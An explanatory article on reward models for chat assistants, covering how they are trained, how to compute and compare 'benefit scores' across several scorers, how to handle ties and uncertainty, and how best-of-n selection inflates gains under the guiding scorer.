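# Scoring improved answers with several reward models: where the scores agree, where they differ, and which gains hold up

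## What a reward model is and what a benefit score measures

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a prediction of how much people would like the answer. Developers of chat assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant then trains against the reward model's scores, because people could not rate every answer it produces during training. The scores can also be used to estimate whether a revision improved an answer, by subtracting the original's score from the revision's. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics do much the same job under different names, since both take in a text and return a measure of its quality.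 Many reward models are free to download, so repeating the measurement with a second one costs little.

In an invented example, a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. The original answer is "Six minutes." The revised answer is "Six minutes from when the water boils, then straight into cold water to stop the cooking." Reward model A gives the original 1.2 and the revision 2.0, while reward model B gives them 0.142 and 0.135. The revision improved the answer according to A but made it slightly worse according to B, and it isn't obvious whether B's drop of 0.007 is trivial or serious.

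Real scorers (reward models used for measurement) do disagree in this way. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, scored 240 pairs of sentence endings that differed only in a pronoun, such as "he could pay with cash" and "she could pay with cash". The open model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B gave the "she" version the higher score in about 27% of pairs, and Eurus-RM-7B did so in about 65%. These shares are sensitive to the prompt, and Skywork's rose to about 39% when the prompt included an explicit instruction to complete the sentence.

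### Learning a score from pairs of answers

The training data for a reward model are comparisons: a prompt, two answers, and a note of which one a judge chose. To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns every item a hidden strength p > 0 and assumes that item 2 beats item 1 with probability p₂ / (p₁ + p₂). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the step from there to the usual formula. Write each strength as p = e^r, where the score r can be any number, and divide top and bottom by e^(r₂):

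P(answer 2 beats answer 1) = σ(r₂ − r₁), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%.

The network is usually an existing language model with a small added linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the answer into a single number. During training, the network scores both answers in a pair, and the loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points, 0.69 if the two are level, and 2.13 if the chosen answer trails by two points. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, and developers commonly stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

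The training labels don't record how much better one answer is than the other. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) points out that a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. The gap between two reward model scores therefore reflects how reliably judges would pick one answer over the other, and only indirectly how much better it is. Some developers have tried to include the size of the preference in training. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the loss for pairs where one answer was strongly preferred, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

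The judges are sometimes language models. Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer, which has ratings from 200 annotators in the United States, and UltraFeedback, which has ratings from GPT-4. A score described as predicting what people like may therefore partly predict which answers GPT-4 rated highly.

### The constant that training leaves open

Suppose someone takes a trained reward model r and builds a second one by adding a number C(x) that depends on the prompt x and not on the answer y. It might be +5 for the egg question and −300 for a question about tax law. The new model is r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x), and for any two answers to the same prompt

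r′(x, y₂) − r′(x, y₁) = [r(x, y₂) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₁) + C(x)] = r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁).

The constant cancels before σ is applied, so every predicted probability and the training loss stay the same. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley-Terry model underdetermined because no number of same-prompt comparisons can favour r over r′. A trained network does return particular numbers, but their overall level for a given prompt is an accident of its starting weights and training, and the judges' choices don't determine it.

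Raw scores are therefore a poor basis for comparison across prompts or reward models. An answer about tax law that scores 3 need not be better than an answer about eggs that scores 1, and two reward models that fit the same data equally well could give the same answer scores of 3 and −40. A single score is not a probability either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that getting calibrated confidence from a reward model requires a separate calibration step. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own C(x). They added a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every pair towards being centred on zero.

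The standard recipe leaves a free constant in the scores for each prompt because it compares answers to only one prompt at a time. Reward models that learn from labels on single answers, such as "toxic" or "factually supported", have no free constant. Comparing answers across prompts would also help, by tying the constants together. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows such comparisons and argues that they can improve annotation quality, because answers to different prompts tend to lie further apart.

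### The benefit score

The benefit score is the revised answer's score minus the original answer's score, for one prompt and one scorer:

benefit = r(x, revised) − r(x, original).

Both answers respond to the same prompt, so C(x) cancels in the difference between their scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, r₂ − r₁ = log[P / (1 − P)], so the benefit score is the log of the odds that a judge would choose the revision. Reward model A's benefit of 0.8 for the egg answer means odds of about 2.2 to 1, or a 69% chance. Benefit scores from a single Bradley-Terry reward model can also be averaged over many prompts because they are all log-odds, even though the raw scores have no common zero.

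The Bradley-Terry reading assumes that each answer has one score. The benefit of going from a first draft to a second plus the benefit of going from the second to a third must then equal the benefit of going straight from the first to the third. But people sometimes prefer the second draft to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. A single score per answer cannot represent such a cycle, a limitation Wang and colleagues mention among the known weaknesses of the approach.

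Subtraction also doesn't remove differences in scale between reward models. In the pronoun test, Ghazaryan and Dönmez averaged the size of the score gap between "he" and "she" versions over 60 occupations and got 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for another open model, ArmoRM. They attribute this difference of four orders of magnitude to the units in which the two models score. Benefit scores from different models can therefore be compared directly by sign but not by size.

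Gehrmann doubts that comparing reward models always makes sense, even in principle. A reward model may encode an organisation's own policy, such as which requests an assistant should refuse, so two such models can score the same answer differently without either being wrong. This concern seems weaker for general-purpose open models, many of which share base models and training data.

### Kinds of open scorer

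Most open reward models, including the best-known series, Skywork-Reward, return only one number. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model in the pronoun test is built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and was trained on about 80,000 preference pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes its successors, eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters trained on 26 million pairs with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The log-odds reading of the benefit score applies directly to models like these. It is less exact for single-score models with a modified loss, such as INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, whose developers had GPT-4o grade how much better each chosen answer was and weighted the pairs accordingly.

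ArmoRM, by Wang and colleagues, scores an answer with a weighted sum of 19 adjusted ratings, among them helpfulness, correctness, code style and safety. A linear layer on top of a frozen Llama 3 network first predicts the ratings, which the developers had rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Most of these ratings rise with wordiness, so ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one, chosen so that the two no longer correlate on a reference dataset. A small gating network then reads the prompt, without the answer, and produces the weights, which are non-negative and sum to one.

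As the weights depend only on the prompt, they are the same for the original and the revised answer, and the benefit score splits neatly into parts:

benefit = Σ gᵢ(x) · [rᵢ(revised) − rᵢ(original)],

where gᵢ(x) is the weight on objective i and rᵢ the corrected rating. An analyst can read off whether a gain came from, say, correctness or coherence. Across prompts the mixture changes, so a gain on a dangerous request and a gain on a maths problem may consist of quite different things. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting the insides of reward models, uses ArmoRM as its stress test and warns against summing it up in any single direction for the same reason.

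The design also explains why ArmoRM's scores are so small. Wang and colleagues trained the gating network with a Bradley-Terry loss in which a factor β multiplies the scores, so the implied probability is σ(β × benefit). They started β at 100 and let training adjust it. If β were still 100, a benefit of 0.01 would imply the same probability as a benefit of 1 from a plain Bradley-Terry model. If reward model B in the egg example were of this kind, with β at 100, its drop of 0.007 would mean a 67% chance that a judge prefers the original, about as strong a preference as A's 69% for the revision.

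Generative reward models are language models that write a critique before giving a verdict. Some score one answer at a time. A typical instruction, which *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) prints in full, asks for a brief justification and then a score from 1 to 10. Subtracting two such scores gives a benefit score, but it is coarse and will often be zero. It can also change from run to run. *IRPM* (2026) treats the score as random because it depends on which critique the model happens to write. Averaging several runs helps, as does turning off random sampling.

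Other generative models read both answers together and name a winner. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the usual way to get a number from them: take the log-probability that the model assigns to the verdict "A" or "B" after its explanation. *UniCreative* (2026) defends pairwise judging for creative writing, arguing that "8/10" is ambiguous without a fixed reference. But a pairwise judge doesn't score each answer separately, so there are no two scores to subtract, and its verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed the order effect by running their judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2, eight times in each order and taking the majority verdict.

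It is not settled which kind predicts preferences best. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model averaged 79.3 over seven benchmarks, against 70.4 for GPT-4o as a judge. On one of the seven, a 32-billion-parameter generative model beat the Skywork model, 83.9 to 82.6. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the comparison comes from Skywork-Reward-V2's own developers.

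### Where the improved answer came from

The meaning of a benefit score of 0.8 depends on how the revised answer came about. In the simplest case, a person or a language model rewrites the original without seeing any scores. An editor might shorten it, for instance, or a model might follow an instruction to add an example. Every reward model that later scores the pair is then an outside scorer, meaning it had no part in producing or choosing the revision.

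A reward model can also be used to choose the answer. The standard procedure is best-of-n, in which a language model generates n answers to the same prompt, a reward model (the guide scorer) scores all of them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Eisenstein and colleagues used n from 2 to 32 for a dialogue task and up to 64 for summaries. Best-of-n doesn't change the language model's weights, and there is a limit to how far it can shift the output. The usual measure of that shift, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's ordinary output, is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64. If the original answer is among the n candidates, the guide scorer's benefit score cannot be negative, whatever the quality of the winner. The same is true of more elaborate searches that keep the original as a candidate. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting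 via Iterative Tree Search* (2025), for example, uses ArmoRM to score each candidate rewrite during the search.

Training goes further than selection because it changes the model itself. In RLHF the developer adjusts the language model's weights to raise the average score of its answers, minus a penalty, λ × KL, for drifting from the starting model. When λ is small, the model can drift far from the starting model to raise the score. The original answer comes from the starting model and the revised answer from the trained one, so a scorer never picks out the revised answer in a separate step. Some methods combine selection and training. Developers sample many answers, keep those with the highest scores and fine-tune the model on them. With either selection or training, the gain tends to be smaller on outside scorers than on the guide scorer.

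Even in unguided revision, if the reviser is a modern chat model, its developers have very likely trained it on preference data, perhaps using a reward model. A scorer built from similar data plays no part in the revision itself, but it is not fully independent of the reviser's habits.

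## How to compare benefit scores from different reward models

Researchers summarise benefit scores from several reward models in different ways, and the choice of summary can change the conclusion. In the following invented example, someone revises one answer to each of five prompts, and scorers A, B and C give these benefit scores:

| Prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +0.02 | +4 |
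| 2 | +1 | −0.01 | +2 |
| 3 | +3 | +0.03 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.02 | −3 |
| 5 | +5 | −0.01 | −14 |

### Measures of gain

If dᵢ is the benefit on prompt i and n is the number of prompts, the raw mean difference is (1/n) Σ dᵢ. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test whether critiques help a language model revise its writing. With the original answer and the reviser held fixed, replacing a small critic with a larger one changed the average gain little. One evaluator did all the scoring, so the gains were in the same units.

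In the example, the raw means are 2.0 for A, 0.002 for B and −2.0 for C. B's mean is a thousandth of A's mostly because B scores on a tiny scale. Averaging the scorers together doesn't help, because B has almost no effect on the result. On prompt 1, the average of the three benefits is (2 + 0.02 + 4) / 3 = 2.007, and it would still be 1.993 if B's benefit were −0.02. A single extreme value can also change a scorer's mean substantially. Without prompt 5, C's mean would be +1.0.

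The win rate is the share of prompts with dᵢ > 0, which is 80% for A, 40% for B and 60% for C. Units and extreme values don't affect it, but it counts a gain of 0.01 the same as a gain of 14. C's mean is negative despite its 60% win rate because C scores most of the revisions higher but one much lower. The win rate is the better guide to a typical answer, while the mean better reflects an occasional large loss.

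Dividing each scorer's mean benefit by s, the standard deviation of its scores on a fixed reference set of answers, puts the scorers on a similar scale and keeps the size of the gains. If s is 4 for A, 0.02 for B and 8 for C, the standardised gains are 0.5, 0.1 and −0.25, and B counts for as much as the others in an average. These values depend on the reference set, because a set that mixes excellent and terrible answers has a large s and makes every gain look small. The analyst should fix the set in advance and measure s among answers to the same prompt, because the arbitrary constant C(x) differs between prompts and would add to the spread. If s were calculated from the five benefits themselves, C's −14 would increase the s that its mean is divided by.

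The implied win probability is the average of σ over the benefits, (1/n) Σ σ(dᵢ). For a Bradley-Terry scorer, it estimates how often a judge would choose the revision. Averaging the benefits before applying σ can give a very different result. C's five probabilities average 53%, but applying σ to C's mean benefit of −2.0 gives 12%. The measure also requires the scores to be log-odds. B's average is 50.05% if its benefits are taken at face value. If B were a model like ArmoRM, each benefit would be multiplied by 100 before applying σ, and the average would be 49.8%, which is below 50%.

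| Measure of gain | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean difference | 2.0 | 0.002 | −2.0 |
| Mean divided by reference s | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.25 |
| Implied win probability | 77% | 50% | 53% |
| Win rate | 80% | 40% | 60% |

### Measures of agreement

Two scorers can give similar gains but differ on which answers improved. The simplest check is sign agreement, the share of prompts on which their benefits have the same sign. A and C agree on prompts 1 to 4, and B and C agree on every prompt except 2, so both pairs have a sign agreement of 0.8. A and B agree on three of the five prompts, which gives 0.6.

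Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two scorers each approve most revisions, they will often approve the same ones even if their judgments are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the sign agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. With win rates w₁ and w₂, pₑ = w₁w₂ + (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂). For A and C this is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, so κ = 0.24 / 0.44, or about 0.55. For B and C chance agreement is 0.48 and κ = 0.32 / 0.52, or about 0.62. The same sign agreement of 0.8 is slightly better evidence for B and C, because they had less chance of agreeing by accident.

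Kappa can be low when nearly every revision wins, even if the scorers agree on most prompts. For example, if two scorers each approve 95% of revisions and their rejections fall on different prompts, they agree on 90% of prompts. Agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly negative. In such cases, a low kappa may only mean that there were too few failures to compare.

Rank correlation measures whether two scorers agree on which revisions helped most. Spearman's coefficient ranks each scorer's benefits from lowest to highest, takes the difference δᵢ between the two ranks on each prompt and, if there are no ties, equals

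ρ = 1 − 6 Σ δᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)].

The rank differences between A and C are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 4 in size. Their squares sum to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. Kendall's coefficient τ is the number of prompt pairs that the two scorers put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. A and C order four pairs the same way and six the opposite way, so τ = −0.2. B gives two prompts the same benefit, so the figures for B below use the tie-corrected versions of both coefficients.

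| Pair | Sign agreement | Kappa | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| A and C | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| B and C | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

A and B have the lowest sign agreement of any pair but the highest rank correlation. This is possible because rank correlation ignores where zero lies, so two scorers could have a ρ of 1 even if one rated every revision as an improvement and the other rated every revision as worse than the original. Sign agreement measures only whether both scorers put a revision on the same side of zero. It makes sense to report both, since they measure different kinds of agreement.

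With more than two answers per prompt, the answers can be ranked within each prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares how different reward models rated answers from eight language models. Because reward models can have very different score ranges, it ranks the eight answers to each of 977 prompts and averages the ranks. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) similarly calculates the correlation between two graders within each prompt and then averages over prompts. Pooling raw scores from all prompts before correlating them would mix in each scorer's arbitrary constants, which can differ between prompts.

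### The transfer ratio

If one of the scorers guided the revision, the transfer ratio measures how much of its gain appears under an outside scorer. It is the gain under the outside scorer divided by the gain under the guide scorer. If A was the guide, the ratio in raw units is 0.001 for B and −1.0 for C, which mostly reflects the scorers' scales. In standardised units, it is 0.2 for B and −0.5 for C. If gain means the win rate minus 50%, it is −0.33 for B and +0.33 for C. Both ratios change sign when gain is measured by win rate, so a transfer ratio is hard to interpret without a stated unit. The ratio also becomes unstable when the guide scorer's gain is close to zero.

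Published results often give enough numbers to divide one scorer's gain by another's. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that uses a reward model to accept or reject text one segment at a time as a language model writes it. With Llama-7B as the writer, the average score from this reward model rose from 5.80 to 8.30. For the same answers, GPT-4's average score rose from 5.26 to 6.28 and Claude-3's from 6.49 to 7.14. Dividing these two gains by the reward model's gain gives 0.41 for GPT-4 and 0.26 for Claude-3. A point from the reward model isn't equivalent to a point from GPT-4, so 0.41 does not mean that 41% of the improvement was real.

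Dividing a method's gain under another scorer by its gain under the guide scorer can still help compare two methods, since the mismatch in units is the same for both. Best-of-n with the same writer gained 1.85 points under the guide scorer, 0.54 under GPT-4 and 0.06 under Claude-3, so its quotients were 0.29 for GPT-4 and 0.03 for Claude-3. The new method gained more under these two scorers per point gained under the guide scorer. With Mistral-7B as the writer, best-of-n had the higher quotient under GPT-4, 0.16 against 0.08, although the new method's total gain under GPT-4 was still larger.

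Ye and Benton avoid the problem of units by using the same scorer in the numerator and denominator. Their "performance gap recovered" is the gain on an outside scorer divided by the largest gain that training directly against that scorer can achieve. In one experiment, they trained the language model Qwen3-8B to write short stories and used Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert grader. Training directly on the expert's grades raised the model's score by 39 points out of 100. Training on grades from Qwen3-8B itself recovered 8% of that gain, or about 3 points. The ratio is easy to interpret but requires a second training run. Its denominator also depends on when that run stops, and Ye and Benton chose the stopping point by hand, based on how much diversity the model's outputs had lost.

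### Differences too small to count

B's benefit is −0.01 on both prompt 2 and prompt 5. If the analyst treats any difference smaller than 0.015 as a tie, B has two wins, one loss and two ties. Counting each tie as half a win raises its win rate from 40% to 60%, so the conclusion under B depends on whether a difference of 0.01 is meaningful.

One way to test a reward model is to see how it scores answers that are equally good. RewardBench 2, a set of tests for reward models, includes a subset called Ties, which has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and for making the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Malik and colleagues found that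 a reward model with a high overall score does not necessarily do well on Ties. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model had the highest overall score in their table, 84.1, but scored 81.2 on Ties, while INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 76.5 overall and 86.2 on Ties.

A model can pass both Ties criteria and still have large gaps between equally good answers if the gap to the wrong answers is larger. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) treats those gaps as a fault in themselves, called oversensitivity. One of its prompts asks for "a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has correct answers from both the singles and the doubles. The first Skywork-Reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Changing the answer from Farah to Djokovic would therefore produce a benefit score of 18 without making it more correct.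 Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, scored −18.8, so replacing Farah with him would count as a small improvement.

Two proposed measures use a tolerance ε, below which a gap between scores counts as a tie. Discriminative ability is the probability that a better answer scores more than ε above a worse one. Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score within ε of each other. On the Ties subset, with ε set to 10% of the spread of scores for the prompt, the first Skywork-Reward model had a discriminative ability of 99.2% and a specificity of 42.4%. ArmoRM had 93.3% and 35.4%. Both models therefore gave scores more than ε apart over half the time to pairs of answers labelled equally good in the benchmark.

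A simple mathematical model from the same preprint shows why adjusting the tolerance ε cannot fully solve this. True quality comes in whole steps, and each score is off by a random amount of up to half a step in either direction. If ε is measured in steps, a real one-step improvement counts as an improvement with probability 1 − ε²/2, and two equally good answers count as tied with probability ε(2 − ε). At ε = 0, every real improvement is counted, but so is every meaningless difference between scores. At ε = 0.5, the two probabilities are 87.5% and 75%. Their average is highest at ε = 2/3, where it is 5/6.

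Viswanathan and colleagues therefore group answers with similar scores into clusters and replace each answer's raw score with the rank of its cluster. To estimate the reward model's uncertainty about an answer, they run it through the model four times, each time switching off a random 2% of the network's units, and measure how much the scores vary. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout. They then use the scores and uncertainties to estimate the probability that any two answers differ by less than a chosen amount Δ. Answers share a cluster only if that probability exceeds a cutoff for every pair in the cluster. With only one original and one revision, the procedure decides whether the two are tied.

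Clustering raised specificity for all four reward models in the test, but it also reduced discriminative ability. For the first Skywork-Reward model, specificity rose from 42.4% to 52.5% and discriminative ability fell from 99.2% to 97.4%. For GRM, another open model, specificity rose from 41.4% to 78.5% and discriminative ability fell from 97.0% to 82.6%. Simply averaging the four dropout runs didn't help, which suggests that oversensitivity is a consistent preference rather than random noise.

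For the Skywork models, Δ was 10 points, and this method can treat a lead of that size as a tie. Under the Bradley-Terry reading, the same lead means odds of about 22,000 to 1, so win probabilities implied by large benefit scores are somewhat suspect. The value of 10 is not a general standard, since it came from a hand-written set of 13 prompts, and ArmoRM's Δ was 0.08. Most reward models also train without dropout, so the uncertainty estimate is only approximate.

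With a generative scorer, a difference can also be too small to distinguish from run-to-run noise. Ye and Benton found that when Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its grades had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. If the errors are independent, the difference between two single grades has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so a benefit of 5 points on one prompt could easily be due to chance.

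### Uncertainty from the choice of prompts

A different set of five prompts would have given different results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard calculation for paired scores. The standard error of the mean is √(Var(d)/n), where d is the score difference on each prompt and n is the number of prompts, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean. This gives 0.04 to 3.96 for A and −8.3 to 4.3 for C. The formula relies on a large number of prompts, so with five these intervals are only illustrative, but C's is wide enough to show that its mean of −2.0 establishes little. Pairing usually narrows the interval because some prompts get high scores for both answers, and this shared part cancels in the difference.

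Miller considers the formula sufficient for simple averages and recommends the bootstrap for more complicated statistics, which would include kappa, rank correlations and transfer ratios. The analyst draws n prompts at random from the original n, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With five prompts, about a third of the draws leave out prompt 5, and most of those give C a positive mean, so the sign of C's mean depends on that one prompt.

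When a bootstrap is used to compare reward models, each draw should use the same prompts for every model. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) compares training methods this way, applying the same resampled examples to every method before taking the difference. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) has paired test items and keeps each pair together when resampling. The equivalent for benefit scores is to keep each original answer together with its revision and every reward model's scores for both.

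A common mistake is to treat related prompts as independent. Ten questions about one document, or one question in ten languages, carry less information than ten unrelated questions. In *What Proves You Wrong*, a 2026 benchmark of research proposals, 1,200 comparisons fall into 200 groups of six, and resampling whole groups made the confidence intervals 11–27% wider than resampling single comparisons. The effect can be much larger on other benchmarks. Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. Repeated runs of a generative scorer also form groups, so if it grades 100 prompts five times each, the sample size is still 100 prompts.

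If the interval is narrow, the result would probably hold for similar prompts under the same scorer. The interval doesn't cover errors in the scorer itself, so a scorer that consistently gives longer answers higher scores would produce a precise but misleading gain. Averaging in more scorers doesn't remove this error if they all share it.

### Reporting only the best result

Someone who wanted to advertise the revision in the five-prompt example could accurately report a mean gain of 2.0 and a win rate of 80% from scorer A alone. Readers wouldn't know that the revision lost on most prompts under B and that one answer's score fell sharply under C.

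Choosing the best of many results exaggerates the gain, even when nobody intends to mislead. Suppose a revision has no effect, and we test it with ten scorers whose errors are independent, using the usual two-sided 5% significance level for each. The chance of at least one significant gain is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%, and the largest of the ten mean gains will, on average, be about 1.5 standard errors above zero. Real scorers' errors overlap, which lowers these figures somewhat. If the gains are compared in raw units, the largest may also simply come from the scorer with the widest scale.

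The winner of a comparison can also be quite unstable. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) compares several language model designs and redraws its set of test tasks 10,000 times. One design came first in 52% of the draws and another in 42%. Removing a single task changed these figures to 27% and 67%. The same method would show how often each reward model gives the largest gain.

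Reporting only the guide scorer's results is probably the most misleading choice, because the method tries to raise that score. Li and colleagues do this for reward model scores, on the grounds that preferences vary slightly between reward models, so other models' scores may not be informative. But readers would want to know if a gain disappears under a slightly different preference. Li and colleagues do include marks from GPT-4 and Claude-3, so readers can see how much smaller the gains were outside the guide scorer.

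The best protection against selective reporting is to name the main scorer and the main measure before seeing any results, and then to publish all the results. If a report tests many scorers for significance, it should also correct for the number of tests. *MuSeToM* (2026), which compares people with 18 language models on two tasks, uses the Holm correction for its 36 comparisons. This correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/36, the second with 0.05/35, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

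### What a complete report contains

The report should give the exact name and version of every scorer, because versions of the same model can perform differently. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 75.5. The report should also give the wording of the prompt, because scores can depend on it, as they did in the pronoun test by Ghazaryan and Dönmez.

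A comparison should include every scorer's result, even those that show no gain, and identify which scorer guided the revision. For each scorer, it should give the number of prompts, the number of independent groups they form, the mean benefit with its interval, the win rate and the tolerance for ties. Miller also suggests publishing the correlation between the paired scores. A small table can show sign agreement and rank correlation between scorers.

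The original answers' scores matter because the difference between two scores doesn't show the starting point. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the unimproved answers an average of 5.26 when Llama-7B wrote them and 7.05 when Mistral-7B did, so on a scale with a fixed top the Mistral answers had less room to improve. Choosing originals for their low scores can also inflate the gain, because some of those scores will have been low by chance and almost any replacement will look better. Publishing the original and improved scores for every prompt lets other people check for this and try other measures.

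Answer lengths before and after revision are easy to include. If the gains are concentrated among answers that grew by half, the reward model may be rewarding length. Comparing scores only for revisions close in length to the original answers would help separate the effect of length from that of quality.

Finally, the report should print the disputed cases in full. In the example, these are prompt 2, where B disagrees with A and C, and especially prompt 5, where A gives its largest gain and C its largest loss. On prompt 5, the revision may have added a confident false claim that only C penalises, or C may be reacting to something harmless, such as a change of format. A person can often tell which by reading the two answers, but not from any summary statistic.

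## Why a gain chosen by one reward model shrinks under another

The top-scoring answer of 16 usually ranks first partly because it is better and partly because the guide scorer overrates it, so the gain measured by that scorer includes some of its own error. A simple statistical model can estimate how much of the gain is error, and how much of that error a second reward model would reveal.

### A score in three parts

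Suppose each answer to a prompt has a true quality Q, and scorer k gives it the score

Sₖ = Q + C + Eₖ.

C is the shared error, which is the same for every scorer. It might be positive for confident-sounding answers if all the scorers learned from judges who liked such answers. Eₖ is the error specific to scorer k. We assume that Q, C and Eₖ are independent and normally distributed over the answers a language model might give, with means of zero and variances q, c and e.

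The scores then have a standard deviation of σ = √(q + c + e). The highest of n scores is mₙσ on average, where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.77 for n = 16. For normal variables, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

E[Q | S = s] = s × q / (q + c + e).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives this formula for a score with a single noise term. Selection raises quality and noise in proportion to their variances. Substituting mₙσ for s gives expected gains of mₙq/σ in quality, mₙc/σ in shared error and mₙe/σ in specific error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) derives the equivalent result for quality when the true reward and the reward model are both linear functions of an answer's features.

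Let q = 1, c = 0.5 and e = 0.5, so that σ is about 1.41. With n = 16, the guide scorer shows a gain of 2.50 over a typical answer. True quality accounts for 1.25 of that gain, and the shared error and the guide's own error account for 0.62 each. An outside scorer's own error had no influence on the choice, so it averages zero for the winner. The outside scorer therefore shows a gain of 1.25 + 0.62 = 1.87, and the transfer ratio is 0.75.

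Comparing the two scorers reveals the 0.62 of the gain that comes from specific error, but not the 0.62 that comes from shared error. More outside scorers wouldn't help, because the scores depend on q and c only through their sum. If q were 0.5 and c were 1.0, the gain would still be 2.50 on the guide scorer and 1.87 on the outside scorer, but true quality would rise by only 0.62. Telling these cases apart requires human judgments or known correct answers.

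If the two scorers' errors have the same variance, the transfer ratio in this model equals the correlation between their scores on unselected answers, so an analyst could predict it before choosing any answers. The ratio also doesn't depend on n. Going from 16 answers to 64 raises every gain by about a third but leaves the ratio at 0.75. A ratio that falls as n grows is a sign that one of the assumptions has failed.

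A noisy outside scorer can also produce a low ratio. If its specific error had a variance of 2.5, its average gain would still be 1.87 in raw units, but its scores would have a standard deviation of 2. Its standardised gain would then be 0.94, compared with 1.77 for the guide, giving a ratio of 0.53.

### Averaging several scorers

A developer could instead choose the answer with the highest average score from K scorers. Averaging leaves Q and C unchanged but cuts the variance of the specific error from e to e/K, so the true gain becomes mₙq / √(q + c + e/K).

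| Scorers averaged | Gain in their average | Gain under an outside scorer | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2.23 | 2.09 | 1.40 |
| Infinitely many | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1.44 |

Averaging five scorers gives about three-quarters of the improvement possible from averaging. Averaging can reach at most 1.44, compared with 1.77 for choosing by true quality.

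As the specific error shrinks, the shared error influences the choice more, and its contribution rises from 0.62 to 0.72. With a very large group of scorers, the entire gain would hold up under an outside scorer, even though a third of it was error. Averaging real scorers will probably help less than the table suggests, because reward models with a common lineage have overlapping errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging and similar methods reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

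### Revisions written without the score

If an editor revises answers without seeing any scores, the process doesn't favour answers that a scorer happens to overrate. Random errors in the two scores average out over many prompts, and the mean benefit needs no correction for selection.

Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove a scorer's systematic biases. Suppose a scorer adds 0.5 for every 100 words, regardless of content, and the editor adds 200 words to every answer. Each benefit score then includes one point for length, so the average does too. Comparing scorers will reveal this bias only if some of them lack it.

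Gao and colleagues describe one way a reward model could come to score longer answers higher. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the model learns to use length as a sign of quality, although padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

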